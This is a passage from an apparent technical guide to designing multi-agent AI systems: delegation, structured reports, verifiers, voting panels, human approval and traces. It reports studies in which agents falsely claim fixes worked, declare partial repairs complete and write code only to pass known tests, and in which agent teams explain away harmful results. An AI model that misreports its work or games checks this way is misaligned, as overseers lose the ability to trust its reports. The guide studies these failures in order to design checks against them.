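The default should be a single agent. Anthropic reports that teams have spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, only to find that better instructions for one agent worked equally well. In its tests, several agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on the same task. It names three situations in which several agents consistently do better:

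- **One part of the work would clutter the context for the rest.** A support agent may need only the status of an order, while the full order history runs to thousands of tokens. A delegate can read the history and return one line.
- **Parts of the work can run in parallel.** The main benefit is that the agents cover more ground. They often take longer overall than a single agent, because they do so much more work.
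- **The work needs specialists.** An agent with more than about 15 to 20 tools starts to choose the wrong ones, and some roles need instructions that conflict, such as sympathy for customers and strictness in reviewing code.

Anthropic recommends giving each delegate only a few tools. Kim and colleagues found that teams did worse on tasks with many tools, but they gave every layout the same set of tools, so their finding doesn't test this advice. Splitting the agents without splitting the tools adds coordination work without reducing the number of tools each agent has to handle. A single agent may also avoid the problem by using a search function that loads tools only when it needs them.

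If one of the three situations applies, Anthropic advises dividing the work by the information each part needs, not by type of activity. The same agent should plan, build and test a feature, because it already knows why it made each choice. Market research on two regions can go to two delegates. Each part also needs a result that someone can check without knowing the full history. Fewer parts are better, since each additional one adds another factor to the multiplication.

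The team can then estimate whether delegation is worth it. If a task has five parts, the rates are those used above, and the orchestrator splits and merges correctly 95% of the time, the task succeeds in 90% of runs when redos are independent of earlier attempts and in 74% when delegates always repeat their errors. Compared with a single agent that succeeds 80% of the time, delegation could be clearly better or clearly worse. The team can't tell which from an estimate, so it has to run both the single agent and the delegating system on the same sample of its own tasks, once with equal budgets and once with the budgets it would really use.

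Delegation is worth its price if

(success with delegates − success alone) × cost of a failure > extra cost per run.

Suppose the delegates succeed on 90% of tasks and the single agent on 80%, but the delegates cost five times as much per run. Over a hundred tasks, delegation prevents ten failures and adds the cost of 400 single-agent runs, so it is worth it only if a failure costs more than forty single-agent runs. A wrong answer about electrical safety rules easily costs that much, but a clumsy first draft that someone will edit anyway probably doesn't.

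## Reducing what the orchestrator has to judge

A team that delegates can still reduce how often the orchestrator has to interpret prose. Ordinary code can make some of the decisions. A clear assignment is harder for a delegate to misread, and a report with named fields lets code check part of what the orchestrator would otherwise have to judge.

### Which decisions belong in code

In most agent frameworks, the model runs the loop and decides when the task is finished. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a mistake for any work whose structure is known beforehand. Its example is a task to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A model in charge of the loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early, whereas three lines of code visit every page once. A better model makes these errors less often, but they still accumulate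 over enough steps.

In this design, a program controls the loops, the branches, the order of steps and the stopping point, and it calls the model only for a judgement or a piece of writing. The model can still steer the work. For example, the program may ask it which stage should come next and branch on the answer, or let it search code for security flaws for a limited number of steps. The context for each call contains the calls that led to it and short summaries of finished work, so it doesn't grow with every step.

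Qi and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on OSWorld, a set of tasks done by operating a computer through its screen. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a limit of 15 steps, the agent completed 93.5% of the tasks in the Chrome browser, 80.0% of those involving several applications and 100% of those in the operating system. On the public leaderboard, the same model running its own loop for up to 100 steps scored 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7%. The leaderboard runs were not a matched control, so better instructions or screen-reading tools could explain some of the gain. The paper's headline comparison, 86.8% against 72.1%, is weaker still because the leaderboard's overall scores evidently include tasks outside these three areas. In the same table, Kimi K2.6 scores below Sonnet in all three areas but above it overall.

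Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three customer-service procedures written as flowcharts. In one version, the LangGraph framework held the flowchart and gave the model only the current step's instructions. In the other, the model received the whole flowchart at the start and followed it on its own. Each version handled 200 conversations per procedure, with another copy of Sonnet playing the customer.

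| Procedure | Failures with LangGraph | Failures with the whole flowchart in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 steps) | 24% | 11.5% |
| Zoom technical support (14 steps) | 9% | 0.5% |
| Insurance claims (55 steps) | 17% | 5% |

Sonnet also scored the conversations, and a conversation failed if it got 3 or less out of 5 for task success. When GPT-4.1 scored the same conversations, the whole-flowchart version still led in task success, accuracy and consistency, but its lead in naturalness almost vanished. The researchers blame the failures on the model's narrow view of each step, though one of their examples is weak evidence for this. They fault the LangGraph agent for treating €2,600 as the budget for a group of four, but the simulated customer had just called it the total for four people.

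The two results conflict less than the titles suggest, because in the LangGraph version an extra model call, rather than code, read the conversation and chose the branch at each fork. The experiment therefore compared a model that judges one step at a time with a model that can see the whole procedure. Dennis and colleagues limit their conclusion to conversations that follow a known procedure, and accept that a framework may still help when a system uses several models or has to change outside databases and files. Most orchestrators with delegates do at least one of these. Qi and colleagues accept that a model may be the better controller for open-ended research.

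Code should make a decision if stored values can settle it, and the model should make it if someone has to understand a text. When the model does decide, it should see the whole procedure. For the report on coffee grinders, the decisions might divide like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Have all three reports arrived? | Code |
| Does the delegate have another attempt left? | Code |
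| Has the run reached its spending limit? | Code |
| Does a growing market conflict with two sellers' withdrawal? | Orchestrator |
| Does the client mean households or cafés? | The client |

### Merging by a fixed rule

Code can also merge results if they come in a comparable form. Qi and colleagues describe a code-review system that assigns one delegate to each changed file. Code then removes duplicate findings and sorts the rest by severity, so the same findings always produce the same list.

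*ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) describes its system for answering multiple-choice questions as deterministic. One model splits a question into three sub-questions, three models each write an analysis of about 500 words, and a merging model reads all three and picks an answer. Code then extracts the answer's letter. The roles and the extraction rules are fixed, but the merging step still depends on one model's reading of three free-text reports. The temperature is set to zero, but that does not guarantee that a hosted model will give the same output every time.

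The ORCH experiment includes a truly fixed merging rule as a baseline, in which three models each return a letter and code picks the majority answer. On 300 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the vote scored 74.0%, the best single model 76.7% and ORCH 81.3%. On a harder version with ten options, the vote scored 50.7% and ORCH 73.3%. ORCH cost about three times as much as the vote and took about four times as long on the first set and six times as long on the second.

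These figures overstate the value of a merging model, because the voters returned only a letter, while ORCH's delegates reasoned at length before answering. A fairer test would take a majority vote among the three written analyses. The models were also old and weak (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-chat and Grok 2), and on MMLU, ORCH's lead over the best of them was not statistically significant. Still, the vote was less accurate than the best single model on both sets, so a fixed rule can make merging repeatable without making it accurate.

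The rule for combining delegates' reports should depend on how serious an error would be. If only one delegate discovered that an amendment had made a safety certificate mandatory, a majority vote would discard that finding. A better rule for safety is that one sourced report of a mandatory certificate holds the launch until someone has checked it.

### Writing the assignment

"Check the safety rules for coffee grinders" leaves the delegate to decide which grinders, which rules and how thorough to be. A fuller assignment could read:

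> Find out which electrical safety rules apply to coffee grinders sold to households in the neighbouring country, and whether any requires a certificate before sale. Leave out grinders for cafés and rules on food hygiene. Use the current text of the law and the regulator's own guidance, not importers' websites. The work is complete when you have named every rule that applies, given the article and the date of the version you read, and looked for later amendments. If you cannot open a text, or if a rule depends on something not stated here, such as the grinder's power, stop and ask.

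This includes the goal, boundaries, suitable sources and output format that Anthropic requires in its lead agent's assignments, though here the report form sets the output format. It adds a test of completion and a rule for when to ask. Anthropic also tells the lead agent how much effort to put into a question. A simple fact calls for one delegate making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison calls for two to four delegates making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may use more than ten delegates.

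The test of completion matters because delegates tend to stop early. Anthropic's guide to multi-agent systems describes verifiers that run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. It advises writing "Run the full test suite and report all failures" instead of "make sure it works". The assignment should also state the test's purpose, since Vaid's agents cheated more often when told what would be accepted.

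A question from a delegate takes one message and some waiting, but if the delegate guesses wrong, the work has to be redone, or is wrongly accepted if nobody notices. The orchestrator should answer only if the client's request contains the answer, and otherwise pass the question to a person. If no one is available, the delegate can continue on an assumption, as long as its report states it.

Boundaries need to be stated explicitly. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave three models notes that contained a confidential fact and asked them to write a text for other people. When the notes only asked them to "use discretion", the models revealed the fact in 38% to 73% of cases. When the notes stated that the fact was confidential, they revealed it in 4% to 6%. Counting paraphrases as well gave higher rates but the same pattern. The models were small or are now old, but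 replacing "focus on the main rules" with a list of what to leave out takes little effort.

How the orchestrator divides the work also determines how much it has to explain in each assignment. When Anthropic divided a team of agents by role, into a planner, a programmer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Closely connected components should stay with one delegate, but a website's front end and back end can go to separate delegates once the interface between them is settled. In the grinder example, the delegate that reads the safety rules should also look for amendments, because its context already shows which version it read. Research on market size and competitors may also belong with one delegate if both depend on the same trade statistics.

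### Keeping the client's requirements intact

Even a careful orchestrator can lose a requirement when it puts the client's request into its own words. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, measured this with 48 invented office tasks, such as granting access to IT systems. Each request contained two mandatory requirements, some preferences and some distracting text. An orchestrator passed the request on to two delegates and a merging agent, in several forms. One was JSON, a standard text format with named fields. In another, the orchestrator copied each requirement word for word and added a rule that code could test, for example that two settings must not add up to more than a limit. The program discarded any quotation that was not in the request, tested the final decision against the rules and allowed one repair before refusing to act. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model,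 and no attacker, the results were:

| Form of the handover | Right decision | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| JSON | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| JSON, with an LLM as checker | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Quotation and rule, with code as checker | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |

JSON alone helped little. Adding the rules stopped most bad decisions but did not produce more good ones than JSON alone, because the system usually refused to act when a decision failed the test. This trade-off is good if a person can take over the refused cases.

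The remaining 14.6% came from requirements that the orchestrator turned into wrong rules. When the researchers supplied correct rules, no decision broke a requirement. The same weakness probably explains why the method did slightly worse than JSON with two other models, with violations rising from 2.8% to 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and from 8.3% to 16.7% for Gemma. However, there were only 36 tasks, and the researchers did not test these differences for significance. A wrong rule can do harm because the program enforces it. The quotation is the safer half of the method because it gives every delegate the client's own words.

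### One report, rewritten

Delegates can report in free text, in strictly structured output such as JSON, or in a mixture of the two. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) describes a mixed form in which agents write ordinary sentences under fixed headings for status, evidence, confidence and next step. The paper compares how much refining a system's prompts improved it under each format. The average gain was 1.6 points with free text, 2.4 with the mixed form and 4.3 with JSON. These gains came from better prompts, not from the formats themselves, but they suggest that a team can tune a system more easily when its messages have a fixed structure.

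Asking for shorter reports is a poor alternative. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) found that passing on an agent's full output was expensive and rarely gave the best results, but that short messages could omit what the next agent needed. Qualifications tend to disappear first. When Wang and colleagues limited handovers to 25 words, no facts were lost, but between 25% and 39% of the phrases that qualified or restricted a fact, such as "not confirmed" or "for the coordinator only", were. Under such a limit, a report on grinder sales would probably keep the 400,000 figure but could easily lose the remark about spare parts, so doubts need their own field.

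The safety delegate in the example reported that it "found no rules that would stand in the way of a launch". In the mixed form, the same work might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Status (complete, partial or blocked) | Partial |
| Sources read | 1. Appliance safety regulation, March 2024 version, saved copy<br>2. The regulator's guidance for importers, saved copy |
| Claim A | The regulation applies to household coffee grinders. |
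| Evidence for A | Source 1, article 2: "mains-powered appliances for preparing food" |
| Claim B | The seller needs a test report but no certificate. |
| Evidence for B | Source 1, article 9: "a test report shall accompany each model" |
| Open doubts | Source 2 mentions an amendment from last year. I could not open it, so claim B may be out of date. |
| Anything else | Two large retailers ask for a voluntary safety mark. |

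The orchestrator can now see that the delegate never read the amendment, which the original sentence concealed. Before the orchestrator reads anything, code can check that:

- the status is one of the three permitted values
- the delegate read at least one source, and every source is of a kind that the assignment allowed
- each question in the assignment has at least one claim that answers it
- each claim cites a listed source, and the quoted words occur in the saved copy

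If one of these checks fails, the program can return the report with the exact reason, without needing a verdict from the orchestrator. It can also stop the orchestrator from merging a partial report as if it were finished. The program should not automatically reject a report that lists an open doubt, because a delegate that gets its work back whenever it admits a doubt may leave that field empty next time.

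The saved copies also follow Anthropic's advice to have delegates store their full work outside the conversation and pass the orchestrator only a reference to it. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, and nobody has to rely on work that has been summarized repeatedly.

### Valid fields with false values

A program can confirm that a report is well formed much more easily than it can confirm that the report is true. Claim B passes every check above, yet article 9 says only that a test report is needed, which doesn't rule out needing a certificate too. Someone still has to check whether the evidence supports the claim, and agents overstate their success often enough to make this worthwhile.

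*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents that turn customers' requests into orders. When the software enforced the format, every order from the strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, had valid fields, but only 81.3% had the right content. That share rose to 83.0% when the researchers asked for the format instead of enforcing it. The weakest model, Gemma-2-2B, also produced only valid orders under enforcement, but 2.0% of them were right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found much the same when models extracted facts from documents. Nearly all the models could write valid JSON, but the best one filled in 83.0% of the values correctly from text and 23.7% from audio.

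A wrong value in a trusted field can be as bad as no field at all. Wang and colleagues attached to each fact a list of the people allowed to see it. With correct lists, the two main models each revealed the confidential fact in none of 48 cases. When the researchers reversed the lists, the models revealed it in 44 and 38 cases, about as often as with no protection.

Fixed fields can also leave out findings that nobody expected. A form about competitors with fields for name, price and market share has no place to report that two sellers withdrew last year. The "anything else" field in the example is for such findings. The orchestrator has to read that field as prose, so some interpretation always remains.

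### Whether forms make models less accurate

A model may reason less well when it has to answer in a set format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic, with answers in free text and in four formats including JSON. All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points when the researchers only asked for the format. Of the four commercial models, three lost nothing, and the oldest, GPT-5-nano, lost about 5 points.

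Software can also enforce a format by blocking every token that would break it. This enforcement added little to the loss in the open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes most of the loss to enforcement, but the two studies disagree mainly because of which models they tested. Enforcement lowered scores by 25.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B, which Lee and colleagues did not test. On Qwen3-8B, which both studies tested, it lowered scores by 1.2 points in one and about 2 in the other.

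The length of the form seems to matter more. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave four models hard mathematics problems with forms of different lengths. With a long form that asked for known values, an approach and verified steps, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because the token limit cut off half of the answers. With a higher limit, it reached 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% although none of its answers were cut off. A short form with one field for reasoning and one for the answer did not noticeably lower either model's score. GPT-4o scored 59% with the short form but only 17% with a form that had just an answer field, because that form left no room to reason.

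The long form may well affect strong models too, although Fan concludes from the first test that it doesn't. In that test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with and without the long form, but when Fan repeated the long-form test later, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, but Sonnet's scores with the shorter forms stayed the same.

Both studies found that the model recovered most of what it had lost when it answered freely first and filled in the form afterwards. A delegate's report fits this order because the delegate has done its research before it reports. The orchestrator's verdicts can also shift with the answer format, so its form should have a field for reasons before the field for the verdict. These tests used exam questions, not reports on finished work, so a team should run its own delegates with and without the form and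 compare how much of the work is right.

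## Checking the work before accepting it

Even a well-completed form contains only the delegate's account of its own work. A stronger check uses evidence from another source. The table starts with the checks that use the most outside evidence.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing the result | Work that did not have its intended effect | Harm that appears later, or where nobody measures | Setting up measurements, and waiting | Actions with a measurable effect |
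| Running tests | Failures that the tests cover | Requirements that nobody wrote a test for | Writing the tests; running them is cheap | Software, calculations, data processing |
| Checking sources | Invented or misread claims | Evidence that neither the delegate nor the checker found | One look-up per claim | Research and data extraction |
| Separate verifier | Unfinished work, and errors that show up on close inspection | Errors it shares with the delegate | At least one more agent run | Tasks with clear criteria |
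| Panel of judges | Mistakes that only a minority of the judges make | Errors that most of them share | One run per judge | Answers that code can compare |
| Human review | Misunderstood intentions and unacceptable risks | Errors hidden behind a fluent report | Minutes of skilled time per item | Any task, in small numbers |

Human review comes last because a person who reads only the report has little more evidence than the orchestrator. A reviewer who examines the work itself can apply any of the stronger checks, but does so slowly.

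### Observing the result

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents repair broken software services. Each of the 20 tasks runs a realistic application with simulated users, introduces a fault and gives the agent an hour to fix it. Two sets of checks, neither of which uses a language model, then decide whether the repair worked. The outcome checks measure speed, errors and completed requests for three minutes after the agent stops. The safety checks restart the service or trigger the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. They also check that the agent damaged no data and made no forbidden changes.

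The researchers tested whether an agent could pass on its report alone by building a version of one task in which no repair could last. A program outside the agent's reach reintroduced the database fault about once a second. The agent had to state whether it had resolved the fault, and only the outcome checks could expose a false answer. In 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved 11 times, and the outcome checks failed all 11. In 17 runs of the ordinary task, it fixed the fault and reported it correctly every time.

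Before each false report, the agent had written a test entry to the database, and the write had succeeded just before the fault returned. An orchestrator that read the whole trace would have found a real, successful test. A check therefore has to run for longer than the fault takes to return. Since the researchers designed this task to be impossible, the rate of 11 in 17 is weak evidence of how often agents misreport ordinary repairs.

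The main experiment included 3,000 runs by ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On tasks with several faults, agents that had carried out only part of the repair declared it complete in 549 of 595 runs. In 1,638 runs the agent took every action in the reference solution, but 41% of those runs still failed. About half of these failures happened because the service had not recovered when the agent stopped, for example because a backlog was still clearing or the fault had left duplicate records. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent made a harmful change after the repair.

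Across all runs, 1,236 passed one set of checks and failed the other, so a team that used only one set would have accepted many bad repairs. Fu and colleagues also tested the checks. For every task, a scripted correct repair had to pass and an agent that did nothing had to fail. Any team can test its own checks this way.

The team can observe an action's effects only after the action is taken, which is too late for a payment or a public announcement. For these, the team can first try the action on a copy of the system or on a small scale, or use one of the other checks. A market report has no immediate effect to measure, so it also needs a different check.

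### Running tests

Tests compare the work with expected results before it goes live, but they cover only the cases their author thought of. Fu and colleagues cite a study by Wang, Pradel and Liu in which 7.8% of all fixes for SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, counted as correct although they failed the developers' own test suite.

The gap is probably wider when the delegate writes the tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that such tests inherit the delegate's assumptions, so they confirm that the program does what the delegate expected. If a delegate thinks prices include tax, its code and tests will both treat them that way. Someone else should write the acceptance tests from the client's requirements.

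A delegate's statement that it tested its work is also weak evidence, because agents nearly always test their work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten models almost always ran explicit checks on their finished work without being told to. The orchestrator should ask for the output of tests that the delegate did not write and cannot edit. It also helps to hide some of these tests from the delegate, because an agent that knows a test may write code just to pass it, as many of Vaid's agents did.

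Tests are also possible outside software. Code can check that the figures in a table add up to the stated total, or that a sales forecast is within a plausible range of last quarter's sales.

### Checking sources

For research, the closest thing to a test is opening the source and checking whether it supports the claim. In the coffee-grinder report, the checker would also search the regulator's site for amendments, because checking only the delegate's sources would miss any document the delegate never opened.

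The delegate can do some of the checking before it reports. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends telling the model to compare each claim with a tool result from the same session. In the company's tests, this nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them, though the guide gives no figures. The instruction would not have prevented the 11 false reports in *Incident-Arena*, because each of those agents had a real tool result to cite.

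Checking every claim in a twenty-claim report takes twenty look-ups. If that is too many, the checker can look up the claims that the conclusion depends on and a few of the others, chosen at random.

### A separate verifier

In Anthropic's verifier pattern, the orchestrator gives a fresh agent the finished work, the criteria for success and the tools to test it. The verifier does not need to know how the delegate arrived at the result, so little information can get lost in the handover. The pattern suits running software tests, checking compliance with written rules and verifying facts or citations.

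*VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why using the same model as both delegate and verifier can work. The verifier can concentrate on one claim at a time, and look up or recalculate a doubtful figure. It can compare several attempts and investigate where they differ. It can also follow a checklist that people compiled from earlier failures, which may include a requirement that every attempt missed.

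A separate verifier still needs a good deal of adjustment. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes a system in which one agent plans a web application, another programs it, and a verifier clicks through the result in a browser as a user would. Agents that graded their own work tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre. The separate verifier was also lenient at first. It found real problems but reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work anyway. The engineer searched its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this for several rounds before the grades were reasonable. Even then, the verifier missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly. But making a separate verifier sceptical was far easier than making the programming agent critical of its own work.

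In a system of three agents, two agreed before each stage of programming on what would count as finished. One stage had 27 criteria. When the three agents were asked to build a program for making video games, they produced one whose games worked, whereas a single agent's game did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version cost over twenty times as much. Some of the improvement may have come from the planning agent.

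The most serious known fault of verifiers is passing work after only one or two tests, which Anthropic calls the "early victory problem". Besides precise criteria, the company recommends three remedies:

- Require tests of several scenarios and unusual cases.
- Include negative tests, which try inputs that should fail. An order form, for instance, should refuse a quantity of minus five.
- State outright that the verifier must run the complete test suite before it marks the work as passed.

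All of these are instructions, which a verifier can misread or ignore. If the tests form a fixed list, code can count the results and block a pass until every test has run.

Few published figures show how many errors a verifier catches. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that operates computers through the screen, with a verifier that reads recent screenshots, the record of actions and the proposed answer. The paper reports that checking at several stages stopped 15% to 20% of errors before they spread, which would mean that most errors got past the verifier. It also reports that evaluation by language models is itself wrong 5% to 10% of the time. It does not explain how either figure was measured, and the models date from 2025.

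### Whether a strong orchestrator still needs one

According to Anthropic, stronger orchestrators increasingly don't need a separate verifier, except when a check requires special tools or the workflow's owner wants a mandatory checkpoint.

Some later evidence supports this view. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises users to delete instructions such as "use a subagent to verify", because the model already checks its work and deleting these instructions saves tokens with no loss in quality. In development tests for *Vestrum* (2026), a method for tuning the software around an agent, adding a reviewer separate from the author did not improve the result of any hidden check, introduced a new failure, and made the runs 2.1 times as expensive.

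But Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends verifiers with a fresh context for long tasks because they tend to do better than a model that criticises its own work. Neither guide includes the comparison behind its advice.

The length and difficulty of the task probably explain much of the conflict. Anthropic reports in its engineering post that after a change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the verifier became unnecessary for work the new model did reliably on its own, but remained useful at the limit of the model's ability. In a music program built with the new model, the verifier found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. The agents in *Incident-Arena* were mostly newer than Opus 4.6, and they often declared unfinished repairs complete. That is evidence for an independent check, though a verifier that only repeated the agent's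 test write could have made the same mistake.

An orchestrator gives a delegate's work a second look only if it inspects the work itself rather than a summary. A team can drop the verifier if the orchestrator does this and the model does the task reliably. The team can test this by running the same tasks with and without the verifier and comparing how much wrong work gets through.

### What voting among agents achieves

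Asking one judge several times removes only its random variation, but a panel of different models can also outvote a mistake that is peculiar to one of them. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a formula for the chance that such a system fails:

system failure = V + (1 − V)·F.

V is the chance that the combining rule itself fails, and F is the chance that too many agents fail together, which means at least two when three agents decide by majority vote. Adding agents can reduce F, but the system's failure rate can't fall below V. V should be small if code counts the votes. If the orchestrator reads the answers and decides which one won, V includes the chance that it makes a mistake.

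The researchers applied this to a task with official answers. Three models read a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and listed its hazard codes. A run counted as correct only if the whole list was right. Each model did ten runs for each of nine chemicals. All three were always right on the two chemicals with a single code, so the failed runs in the table come from the seven with several codes. The estimated failure rates assume that 80% of the chemicals in real use have several codes.

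| | Failed runs | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote was far better than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, they would fail together in about 10.1% × 42.9% = 4.3% of these runs, or three out of 70. No run had such a double failure, but with so few chemicals that could be chance. The one failed vote occurred after a server error removed Gemini's answer, which meant the other two models had to agree, and one of them left out a code. A team should test what its voting rule does when an answer is missing.

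Suppose the voter fails on 5% of requests. The models' separate results put F between 3.5% and 6.1%, so the system fails at a rate between 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.035 = 8.3% and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.061 = 10.8%. That is about as often as Gemini, the middle model, fails alone, so the vote has lost nearly all its advantage over it.

The study is small, and its estimates treat repeated runs on one chemical as independent, so the true uncertainty ranges are probably wider. Its advice to compare a panel with the best single model, not the average one, is still sound. A team with an answer key can find the best model and use it alone, while a team without one can use a vote to avoid relying entirely on what might be the worst model.

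### Shared errors

Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as correct. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth

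k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)·φ]

independent votes. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but human votes were less alike, equivalent to between four and six independent votes. The panel included models as old as GPT-4o, so the exact correlation between judges may have changed.

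*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern with multiple-choice questions. A majority of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. Mixing different kinds of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were also correlated between language models and models built for grading.

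Disagreement in a panel is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that the work is right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models share a consistent error, there is no contradiction to detect. As with redone work, checking different evidence should help more than adding models. In the supply-chain case, a judge that opened the original chart would have caught the misread figure.

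### Responsibility for the whole result

Every part can pass its own check while the assembled result fails. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers that all used the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

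With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An owner therefore can't use tests of one agent to predict how a team will behave.

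To find the cause, the researchers had another model read and label the transcripts. Agents in teams ran the assembled program on real data less often, so they found fewer harmful results. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. After the analysis adjusted for testing, finding problems and fixing them, the average gap on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. The labelling model had to quote evidence for each label, but it knew how each run had ended, which may have exaggerated the connection between these behaviours and the outcomes. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

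The researchers tried having the programmers review each other, adding a dedicated reviewer for each programmer, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two strongest models.

Making one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the complete system and free to change any file, helped most. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a safety specification before dividing the work, the gain was 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable across models and tasks.

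The experiment used only Claude models, and it measured how agents resolve a conflict between goals, not how many mistakes they make. The remedy should still apply here, because an orchestrator also divides work so that each delegate sees only its own part. One agent should receive the client's original requirements and the assembled result, with the authority to correct any part of that result.

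### When a person must approve

Human review is slow and imperfect. Peng and colleagues' labelling took 12 minutes an item, and at that rate one person gets through 40 items in an eight-hour day. A reviewer who receives hundreds of requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them. AI assistance can also make people overconfident. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but felt more confident about it.

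On live systems, however, people can be much safer than agents. Fu and colleagues cite *DBA-Bench*, a test in which human database administrators repaired 93.4% of faults safely, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending a case to a person when the agents disagree, and counting that person as one more component with a failure rate. This saves reviewers' time, but they will never see errors that all the agents share. They should therefore also review a random sample of the cases on which the agents agreed.

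Some actions need approval however confident the agents are. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 tells the model to pause for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes in the task's scope, and information only the user has. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* lets the model carry out reversible steps that follow from the request, but requires the user's approval for risky or destructive ones.

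If the rule that destructive actions need human approval is only in the prompt, the model decides which actions count as destructive. It is safer to list payments, deletions, contracts and publications in code and block them until a person approves. The approver should see the exact action, the evidence for it and any failed checks, because a summary from the orchestrator would depend on the same interpretation that the approver needs to check.

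For the maker of coffee grinders, the choice of checks might look like this:

| Cost of an error | The action can be undone | The action cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The orchestrator's own verdict, with a random sample checked later. *Example: an internal draft of the market report* | A check of the facts against their sources before the action. *Example: an email asking a supplier for prices* |
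| Medium | Tests before the action and observation afterwards. *Example: new prices in the online shop* | Source checks and a separate verifier, then a person's approval. *Example: a paid order for 50 sample grinders* |
| High | Tests and a trial on a copy, a person's approval, then observation with a way back. *Example: a change to the live stock database* | Source checks, a verifier for the whole result, and approval by a person who has seen the evidence. *Example: a contract to make 100,000 grinders for the new market* |

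## Monitoring a running system and finding the step that failed

Some wrong work will get past every check. An orchestrator that judged well in testing may also judge differently after a model update or when it receives new kinds of tasks. A team can notice these problems only if it stores the verdicts and reviews them regularly, and it has to find the step that failed before it can fix the cause.

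### What a trace has to contain

A trace is the stored record of a run. To reconstruct a verdict from it, an engineer needs everything the orchestrator had in front of it at the time, plus what happened afterwards. For the safety report on coffee grinders, the record of one verdict could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The exact version name, temperature, reasoning allowance and standing instructions |
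| Assignment | The full text that the safety delegate received |
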